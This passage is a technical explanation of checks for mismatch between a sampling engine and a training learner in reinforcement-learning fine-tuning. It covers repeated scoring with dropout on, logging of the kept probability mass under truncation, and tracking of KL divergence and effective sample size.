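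**Scoring the same text twice** with the same weights, the same batch and the model in training mode isolates randomness in the learner. If large differences disappear when dropout is off, dropout caused them. Any small differences that remain come from operations whose order varies between passes. Repeating the test with the same text but different texts around it in the batch shows how much rounding depends on the batch. The test misses any error that is the same in both passes, including errors in temperature or truncation and a constant difference from the sampling engine. A new LoRA adapter also passes because it doesn't affect the model's output yet, so the test should also use a checkpoint from later in training.

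**The kept mass** measures truncation directly, without the noise of comparing two programs. The log should include its average and lowest percentiles, since the average stays close to 1 even when a few uncertain positions lose a large share of their probability. The kept mass does not detect a temperature mismatch, dropout or outdated weights. A value close to 1 also does not prove that the filters are harmless, because the drift in Wang and colleagues' experiments was substantial at an average of 0.99.

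The kept mass is useful to log throughout a run because truncation can worsen as the learner changes. Wang and colleagues also recommend logging the net advantage and the average sharpness gap. In their runs with rising entropy, the gap grew from 0.003 to between 0.04 and 0.08 before entropy neared its peak. For mismatch that leaves every token possible, the training library SWIFT can record the KL divergence, the effective sample size and the share of capped or discarded weights without applying a correction. A team can then measure the mismatch before deciding whether to correct it.
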